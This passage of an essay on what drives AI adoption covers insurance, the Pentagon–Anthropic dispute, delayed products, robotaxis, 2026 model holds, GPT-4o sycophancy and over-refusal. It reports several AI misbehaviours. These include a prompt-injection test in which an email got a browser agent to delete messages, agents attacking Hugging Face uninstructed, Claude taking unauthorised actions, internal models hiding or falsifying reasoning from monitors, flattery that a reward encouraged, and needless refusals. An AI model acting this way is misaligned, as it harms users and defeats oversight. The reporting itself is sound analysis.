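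Insurers can make approval harder without testing anything. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Suppose an unnoticed error costs a firm $50,000 and checking a result costs $4. If insurance pays 90% of the loss, the firm bears $5,000, and it gains from dropping the check once the AI is more than 99.92% reliable. Without cover, the threshold is 99.992%. A system that is right 99.95% of the time would go from unchecked to checked use because of a change in the firm's policy, with no change in the AI. (This ignores premiums, which an insurer would raise if it expected to pay more claims.)

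According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This matters more for suppliers and for buyers in critical industries than for a firm that uses AI to draft letters.

In guidance published in May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in allied countries advised organisations to start AI agents on low-risk tasks and give them no more access than they need. A security department that follows this advice will limit how deeply its organisation uses agents more than whether it adopts them. It will approve an agent that sorts incoming email well before one that can also send payments, and a lower failure rate would be one reason to give agents more access later.

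### Whether compliance speeds up purchases

There is little evidence that better safeguards lead organisations to approve AI sooner. The best example is JPMorgan, where 200,000 people got access within eight months of the bank providing a secure environment. But a bank that builds its own platform has already decided that it wants AI, so the speed of the rollout only shows what happens after approval.

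A good test of whether certification speeds up adoption would measure how long a supplier's customers take to go from first contact to a signed contract, comparing similar customers before and after the supplier gets its certificate. No supplier seems to have published this. Comparing certified suppliers with uncertified ones wouldn't show the effect reliably, because suppliers tend to get certificates when they start selling to large organisations, and those suppliers also have the most salespeople and the best-known products.

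Most respondents in the survey Pogorelec reports wanted both faster approval and more effective control, but what they wanted can't show that more control would speed up approval. More control could just as easily slow it, for example by requiring another form.

### A buyer that wanted fewer safeguards

The requirements organisations set before allowing AI can also work against safeguards. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military use of Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

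After months of negotiation failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Anthropic sued over both designations, and the courts have disagreed:

- In late March, a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the government's actions temporarily. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* quotes the court as calling the designation "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious".
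- On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.
- On August 27, Lin ruled that the designation in her case was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.
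- On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

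Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which failure mattered. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon worried that a model would refuse at the wrong moment. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

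The earlier example of a chatbot that blocks its 25 least certain answers shows why such a buyer might reject a safeguard. In that example, the only harm from blocking an answer was that the user lost any benefit it would have had. Suppose each refusal also does harm *r*, where *v* is again the benefit of a right answer and *c* the harm from a wrong one. The chatbot is then worth 70*v* − 5*c* − 25*r* with the safeguard and 80*v* − 20*c* without it. The safeguard is an improvement only if 15*c* is greater than 10*v* + 25*r*, which is impossible for any positive *v* if a refusal does at least three-fifths as much harm as a wrong answer. A commander who depends on the system in the middle of an operation could plausibly be in that position, unlike someone drafting an email.

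However, a refusal does less damage if the user knows about it in advance. Anthropic had told the Pentagon which two uses it would not allow, so the military could in principle have planned to use something else for them. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the government can't use this law to blacklist a supplier merely for being open about its limits and enforcing them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could still make it unreliable for military operations.

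How much the case shows about buyers' preferences depends partly on which court is right about the Pentagon's motive. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. If she is right, the designation was mainly a punishment and is weak evidence of how the Pentagon rated the product. But nobody disputes that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove the limits before the designation. At least one very large customer wanted a product with fewer safeguards and was willing to lose the supplier over it.

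### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Little of that can be current government revenue, because government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). A loss of $2 billion a year would equal 1% of revenue only if the company brought in $200 billion a year. The ban may have reduced the government's share, and the estimate presumably includes contracts that Anthropic expected to win. Even so, most of the billions would have to come from commercial customers or from future sales, which are hard to verify. Anthropic also made the claim as a party to a lawsuit.

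Anthropic could plausibly lose commercial business because the restriction also affected companies that did not object to its safeguards. After the April ruling, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A contractor that does both kinds of work would have to keep two AI systems apart or use another supplier for everything, which is simpler. Either way, the contractor need not use less AI.

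Consumers seem to have reacted the opposite way. Within days of the president's order, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store. These people were responding to a safeguard that hardly any of them would ever encounter, so the downloads may show approval of the company's stand, or just curiosity about a company in the news. Downloading a free app is also a much smaller commitment than signing a contract, and some of the new users had presumably come from ChatGPT.

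According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections, and that the company could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. A company going public has strong legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence that customers have held back. In September, the month Anthropic lost the appeal, more businesses on Ramp paid it than paid OpenAI.

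In the same document, Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are incomplete, and that people have got around them and may do so again, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A bank's security department might read this and ask for more protection, while the Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions. These requests don't necessarily conflict, because a bank mostly wants the model to resist attackers and protect its data, while the Pentagon objected to limits on what its own staff could ask for.

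Governments can also interrupt a product after customers have approved it. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers can't prevent this with more careful testing, but they can pay a second supplier. Many businesses on Ramp already do, though there are many other reasons to do so.

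## Products delayed or withdrawn because they failed

A security department can keep an AI product out of one organisation, but a developer that thinks its product fails too often can withhold it from everyone. Hardly anyone uses the product during such a delay, so a fix that ends the delay can change adoption far more than a similar fix to a product already on sale. Companies have also withdrawn products after launch, and some of those products never came back.

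### Siri and Alexa+

In June 2024, Apple announced that Siri, its voice assistant, would soon draw on a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple postponed these features in March 2025. Bloomberg reported that the head of Siri had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Apple executives later said that the first design worked, but not reliably enough to release.

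Apple took 18 months to fix Siri. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, says Apple tore it "to the ground" and rebuilt it, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. The new version runs on Google's Gemini models. It came out on September 14, 2026, as Pandey (2026) reports in *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you'll actually notice*. It has been out for less than three months, which is too short to show whether people talk to it more. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called it practical but plain.

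The delay didn't obviously reduce Apple's phone sales. iPhone revenue rose 23% to a record in the last quarter of 2025, when the new Siri still hadn't been released. iPhone owners could also install ChatGPT, and Siri had been able to pass questions to it since December 2024. So the delay reduced what people did with Siri, but probably had a much smaller effect on how much they used AI.

Voice assistants may need to be more reliable than chatbots because checking their work takes longer relative to the task. Setting a timer takes a few seconds, and so does confirming that the assistant set it. In the simple model above, checking is never worthwhile when it takes as much effort as the task, so people either trust the assistant or do the task themselves. A chatbot that drafts a good letter 80% of the time is useful because reading a letter is much quicker than writing one, but an assistant that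 sends the right message to the right person 80% of the time is a liability.

Amazon delayed its assistant for a similar reason. It demonstrated a version of Alexa built on generative AI in September 2023, but customers couldn't use the product, Alexa+, until March 2025. In January 2025, Rohit Prasad, who led the work, told the Financial Times that hallucinations had to be "close to zero". It isn't clear that Alexa+ met this standard, because Amazon didn't publish an error rate and early users complained about mistakes in basic tasks. Amazon may have accepted more errors than it had planned, since ChatGPT already offered voice conversations.

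Alexa+ reached a million people by June 2025 and became available to everyone in the US in February 2026, about 28 months after the demonstration. Amazon says customers have two to three times as many conversations with it as with the old Alexa. This is some evidence that use rises when a delayed product is released, but the first users were probably keener than average, and Alexa+ can do more than the old Alexa, in addition to making different mistakes.

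### Anthropic's browser agent

In a staged release, a developer offers a product to a few users first and widens access as the failure rate falls, which makes it easier to track that rate alongside the number of users. The best example is Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's agent that reads pages, clicks and types in the user's web browser. Its main weakness was prompt injection. Before launch, Anthropic ran 123 test attacks covering 29 scenarios. In one, an email told the agent to delete messages for security reasons, and the agent did so without asking the user.

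| Stage | Who could use the agent | Test attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Anthropic's own testers | 23.6% without safeguards |
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, the most expensive individual plan | 11.2% with safeguards |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | About 1%, on a new test with a new model and safeguards |
| December 2025 | All paying subscribers | No new figure at this stage |

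The fall in the share of successful attacks from 11.2% to 1% isn't a clean comparison because Anthropic changed the test. In November, it used an attacker that adapted its methods and could try many times, which is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks. But Anthropic's earlier model and safeguards let through about 11% of attacks on the new test, so the improvement looks real.

Anthropic said that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk, but it widened access anyway. It hadn't announced in advance what rate would be low enough, so outsiders can't tell how much the lower rate influenced the decision. Competition may also have mattered, since OpenAI had launched its own AI browser, Atlas, for Mac users in October, with an agent for paying customers. Anthropic announced who could use its agent but not how many people did, so the announcements show that access grew along with the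 fixes, but not that the fixes increased use.

### Why a fix matters more during a hold

Suppose a developer will release an agent once its failure rate falls to 1%. The rate is 8% now and halves every two months, so the release is six months away. An extra fix that halves the rate immediately would bring the release forward by two months. If the agent then gains 100,000 users a month, from the original release date onward it will have 200,000 more users than it would have had without the fix, as long as it keeps growing at that rate.

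The same halving after the release, from 1% to 0.5%, might attract hardly anyone, because people notice small changes in error rates slowly, if at all. During a hold, only the people running the tests have to notice the improvement, and they measure the failure rate directly. The effect on adoption of a fix that ends a hold therefore doesn't depend on premise 2.

A stricter test delays adoption. If the developer lowers its limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, customers get the product two months later. Showing that the agent meets a stricter limit also takes longer. By the rule of thumb above, a tester needs about 300 consecutive error-free results to be confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be confident that it is below 0.1%.

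It can be impossible to test adequately for rare, serious failures before launch. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that a self-driving car would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance, which makes it impractical to require this proof before carrying passengers. Staged release lets developers gather the evidence from a small number of users, though those users bear more of the risk.

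### Withdrawals at McDonald's and Klarna

McDonald's tested an AI system from IBM that took drive-through orders at more than 100 US restaurants, and announced in June 2024 that it would end the trial by late July. Customers had posted videos of the system adding bacon to ice cream and putting hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets in an order. In 2021, McDonald's chief executive had said the system was about 85% accurate. Analysts later estimated that its accuracy was in the low 80s and would have to reach about 95% before a national launch.

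At 85% accuracy, an order-taking system gets about one order in seven wrong, so an employee has to listen in. Listening takes nearly as long as taking the order, so the system saves little labor and could be worth abandoning even though it was right most of the time. Voice assistants have the same problem.

The failure ended one supplier's trial and delayed adoption at McDonald's, which said it still expected to use voice ordering in future. Other chains went ahead with similar systems. Taco Bell had AI taking orders at more than 500 restaurants by August 2025, when it too began to reconsider where the technology worked well.

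Klarna, a Swedish payments company, only partly reversed its move to AI customer service. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 employees. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

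By November 2025, Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of about 850 employees, although many commentators had treated its use of human agents as a retreat from AI. Klarna never stopped using the assistant and seems to have used it more heavily. It gave no error rate, so it is hard to say whether the assistant improved or human agents took the cases it handled badly. Either would let a company keep using AI that still fails.

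### Cruise and Waymo

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of the crash, and Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars across the country.

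Cruise fixed the software quickly, recalling 950 cars by early November to change how they respond after a collision. This didn't end the hold, because the state also said Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its vehicles. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. As with the workplace bans, a fix helps only if it addresses the objection, and a software update can't show that a company will be honest about future crashes.

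GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, about 14 months after the suspension. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had permission to operate in the same city and kept expanding. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and over 400,000 in February 2026, across six US metropolitan areas. Waymo reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places, based on 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Its own researchers did this analysis, although they have published the data and methods. The mileage is less than half of RAND's 275 million miles, so it is stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

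Cruise's safety record is harder to judge because its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver when it stopped, too few to estimate how often they caused serious injuries. California had already asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, but it kept operating while it worked on the problem. So a failure alone doesn't determine whether a service survives.

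Money also matters. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by closing its robotaxi service, and it needed cash for its main carmaking business. Waymo raised $5.6 billion seven weeks before GM gave up, and another $16 billion in February 2026. Uber, which was also losing money, suspended its self-driving tests for nine months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. It sold the self-driving unit in 2020.

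I think Cruise stopped because of safety and never restarted because of money, though the two are hard to separate completely. The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 people per car, many of them helping remotely when the cars got stuck, so less reliable cars also cost more to run. Investors may also have funded Waymo partly because of its safety record. If so, its earlier safety work later sped up adoption by bringing in money for more cars.

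Cruise's case also gives a rough way to judge whether extra testing is worth the delay. Suppose two more months of testing would have cut the chance of a 14-month shutdown from 20% to 5%. On average, that would save 2.1 months of shutdown, slightly more than the two months spent testing, even ignoring the harm to the pedestrian. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows that stricter testing doesn't always slow adoption in the long run. It does slow adoption when serious failures are unlikely or when a company can recover from them quickly.

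### The strongest models of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed AI models because the safeguards couldn't yet reliably stop attackers from using them to break into computer systems. The delays weren't due to poor results for customers.

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic wanted defenders to use it first. Anthropic planned to release models this capable widely only after developing safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

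Anthropic and about 50 partners used the product during the hold and had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

On June 9, 63 days after the restricted launch, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a general method, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

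A restriction like these safeguards can raise or lower adoption, depending on what customers would have had without it. If Fable 5 had already been on sale without the safeguards, adding them would have made it less useful to some customers and given most of them nothing. But the realistic alternative was no public release. Compared with that, customers gained a stronger model in over 95% of sessions and lost nothing in the rest. Anthropic said it deliberately made the safeguards too broad so it could release the model sooner. Two months later, it cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

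Computing capacity can still limit a model's use after a safety hold ends. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until it had more computing capacity. Fable 5 cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview, so even a rapid rise in use wouldn't show how much the safeguards contributed.

OpenAI's hold on its Astra model was shorter. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and slowed its development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached this level, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each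 step.

| Model | Hold began | Release | Gap | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | April 7 | June 9 | 63 days | Hacking and most biology and chemistry requests |
| Fable 5, under US export controls | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days | Not a developer's decision |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7 | September 3 | 27 days | The most advanced hacking abilities |
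| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Described in August | None planned | Open | Everything, outside the company |

Part of Astra's delay came from a different failure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training new models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and used the time to strengthen its internal safeguards. Astra itself was not involved in the attack. Customers were unhappy with the gradual rollout that followed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The hold had therefore blocked some demand, though the complaints don't show how much.

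Safety work can also delay products that have nothing wrong with them. After Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Customers may have got a more reliable product, but they waited longer for new features.

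### The case for slowing down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. His second is that in the attack on Hugging Face, agents cooperated against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

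The essay proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI behave as intended.

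Pacing would not directly reduce the use of models already on the market. A firm could keep finding new uses for Fable 5 while Anthropic spent longer on its successor, and many firms have barely begun to use existing models. But pacing would delay uses that need a more capable model, which would hurt the heaviest users most. It could also speed up adoption later if it prevented a disaster that would have led governments to shut down AI services, as California did with Cruise.

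Amodei wants companies to slow down together, partly so that none of them loses its commercial advantage. This suggests he expects a company that slows down alone to lose customers. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't easily check how many sales a company gave up.

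More than two dozen people told Axios in November that the next hold on a model's release could be much harder to lift. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and describe fears rather than measured failure rates, but they have seen models that outsiders haven't.

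The main difficulty is that the tests are becoming less reliable. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If the failure rate falls from 8% to 1%, the developer then can't be sure whether the model has improved or has learned to pass the test. In that case, better ways of checking the model could bring its release forward more than further training that makes it look safer.

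OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back models even when this was costly, but also that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already using the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work in August. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many experimental versions it never meant to sell, so safety may not be the reason it wasn't released.

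Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The companies could sell products that rely on such a model without giving customers direct access to it. A drug company, for example, might buy a list of promising molecules that the model had identified. The drug company would appear in payment data as an AI customer, although only the developer's staff would use the model.

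## Fixes that remove something users want

Once a product is on sale, a fix changes something people already use, and some of them may have preferred the old version. Premise 3 is that the fix does not take away more than it gives. This was false for anyone who wanted dinner ideas from the chatbot that blocked its 25 least certain answers. The premise has also failed for real products, most visibly when OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering.

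### GPT-4o

An AI system is sycophantic when it flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. In spring 2025, OpenAI tested several versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It used A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare them with everyone else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of the employees said users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI released it on April 25.

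OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames the model's flattery partly on a new training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs up. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users complained almost immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, so it was the default for only about three days, too short to show whether the extra daily visits would have lasted. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory and recent information, which may have contributed to the test result.

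OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. In early August, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and was better at recognising a mental health crisis. Most users lost access to GPT-4o at the same time.

Protests under the hashtag #Keep4o began within hours of OpenAI removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and within days the company brought it back as an option for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27% described an attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how strongly some people felt but not how many felt that way.

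Users objected to more than the loss of flattery. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorts about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme, includes complaints about reduced abilities, more rigid behaviour and how OpenAI handled the switch. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used AI models to classify posts from 20 Reddit forums. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5 points. Many users said the forced change had disrupted their writing or coding. Sentiment partly recovered with the next version, GPT-5.1.

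Complaints don't reliably show how much people use a model, though. The most negative reaction Rahimzadeh and colleagues found was to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, largely because so many people wanted to use R1 that the service kept failing.

The best public evidence that the safer model reduced use comes from inside OpenAI. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. As reported, neither the announcement nor the memo includes a measured loss in use. Turley also said that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, so some users may have left for better rivals.

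ChatGPT kept growing overall. It had about 800 million weekly users that autumn and, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a billion in 2026. If the fix affected the number of users, it probably slowed growth without reversing it.

OpenAI then restored some of the warmth. It let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it made the default personality of one GPT-5.2 model more conversational, according to OpenAI. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would make it at least 200,000. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so more people may have missed it than these figures suggest, but they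 were probably still a very small share of ChatGPT's users.

But a small group can account for a lot of use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

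Suppose that 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 users visit it 10 times a month and the other 100 visit 60 times. If a fix halves the visits of the heaviest users, total visits fall by 20%, but adoption doesn't change because all 1,000 people still use the chatbot. When someone spends hours a day with a chatbot that confirms their delusions, the fix is meant to reduce their use.

### Experiments on flattery

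Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from everything else that changes when a company replaces a model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being on the side of a dispute that online commenters had judged wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. In both experiments, people rated the flattering AI's answers 9% higher and trusted it 6% to 9% more. They also became less willing to apologise or make amends.

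In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of an AI. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The participants then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

Conlon and Schwardmann studied less personal decisions. Each of their 1,500 participants made 10 economic decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. For each decision, they chatted with an ordinary AI, with one told to be more sycophantic, or with none. After each chat, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and some of them got their choice.

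| Experiment | What the flattering AI was compared with | Willingness to use the flattering AI again |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that treated the user's actions as wrong | 13% higher in both experiments |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI and a challenging AI | 54.6% chose it; choosing at random would give 33.3% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary AI | 1.5 percentage points lower, where the average was 65% |

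The studies used different comparisons, so these results don't necessarily conflict. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the alternative had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. No company would sell a chatbot that does this to everyone, so the 13% measures the gap between approval and disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI is a fairer alternative, though it was probably blander than a commercial product, because a second AI pass removed any validating language from its answers.

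By contrast, the ordinary AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 points less willing to use it again, which could be chance, but the experiment gives no sign that people want more flattery than they already get.

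Most likely, people want some agreement and lose interest when there is too much or too little. If so, a company would lose few users by removing the excessive agreement of April 2025, but more by removing all validation, especially in conversations about personal problems. The main evidence against this is OpenAI's A/B test, in which users came back more often to an extra-flattering version. But that version also had other improvements, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of the effect.

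None of the experiments let people give up AI and, say, ask a friend instead, so they are better evidence about which chatbot people would pick than about whether they would use one. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the people who chose the flattering AI mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

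### Refusals and approval prompts

In 2023, users often complained that chatbots refused harmless requests. Meta's Llama 2, for example, could refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which just means stopping a program. Claude 2 had a similar reputation, and when Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it conceded that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily. Llama 2 was free to download, so some developers retrained it to stop refusing and shared the result. This shows that some people wanted the safeguard gone, but not how many would otherwise have stopped using the model.

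In January 2026, OpenAI said it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*. OpenAI didn't say how often these happened.

Some refusals come from separate filters that screen what the user types and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reports a test of such filters on 5,000 real conversations with Claude. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

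An increase of that size could matter to a heavy user if the supplier passed it on, but the recent fall in token prices on Ramp would have cancelled it out within a month. Part of that fall may have come from customers switching to cheaper models. Even so, prices have been falling fast enough that customers would probably not notice the cost of a filter.

The refusals matter more because they aren't spread evenly. A filter meant to block help with biological weapons will hardly ever stop someone planning a holiday, but it may repeatedly stop a biologist. Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but the share was presumably much higher for a laboratory that mostly asks about viruses, giving it more reason to look for another supplier.

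Approval prompts affect everyone who uses an agent for real work. In the simple model above, a worker gains $5.90 per task by using a 99% reliable agent and checking its work. If a safeguard makes the agent ask permission before each action and every prompt takes 50 cents of the worker's time, ten prompts reduce the gain to $0.90, and with twelve the worker is better off without AI. The agent may also sit idle while it waits for an answer, and a worker who has approved dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the prompts.

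Prompts can still be worthwhile if they replace the final check or prevent a loss that the final check would find too late, such as a deleted folder. A developer can keep most of that benefit by prompting users only before actions that are hard to undo. In the example, two such prompts would cost $1 and leave a gain of $4.90.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also remove an ability from the model itself. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the change amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase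 hacking.

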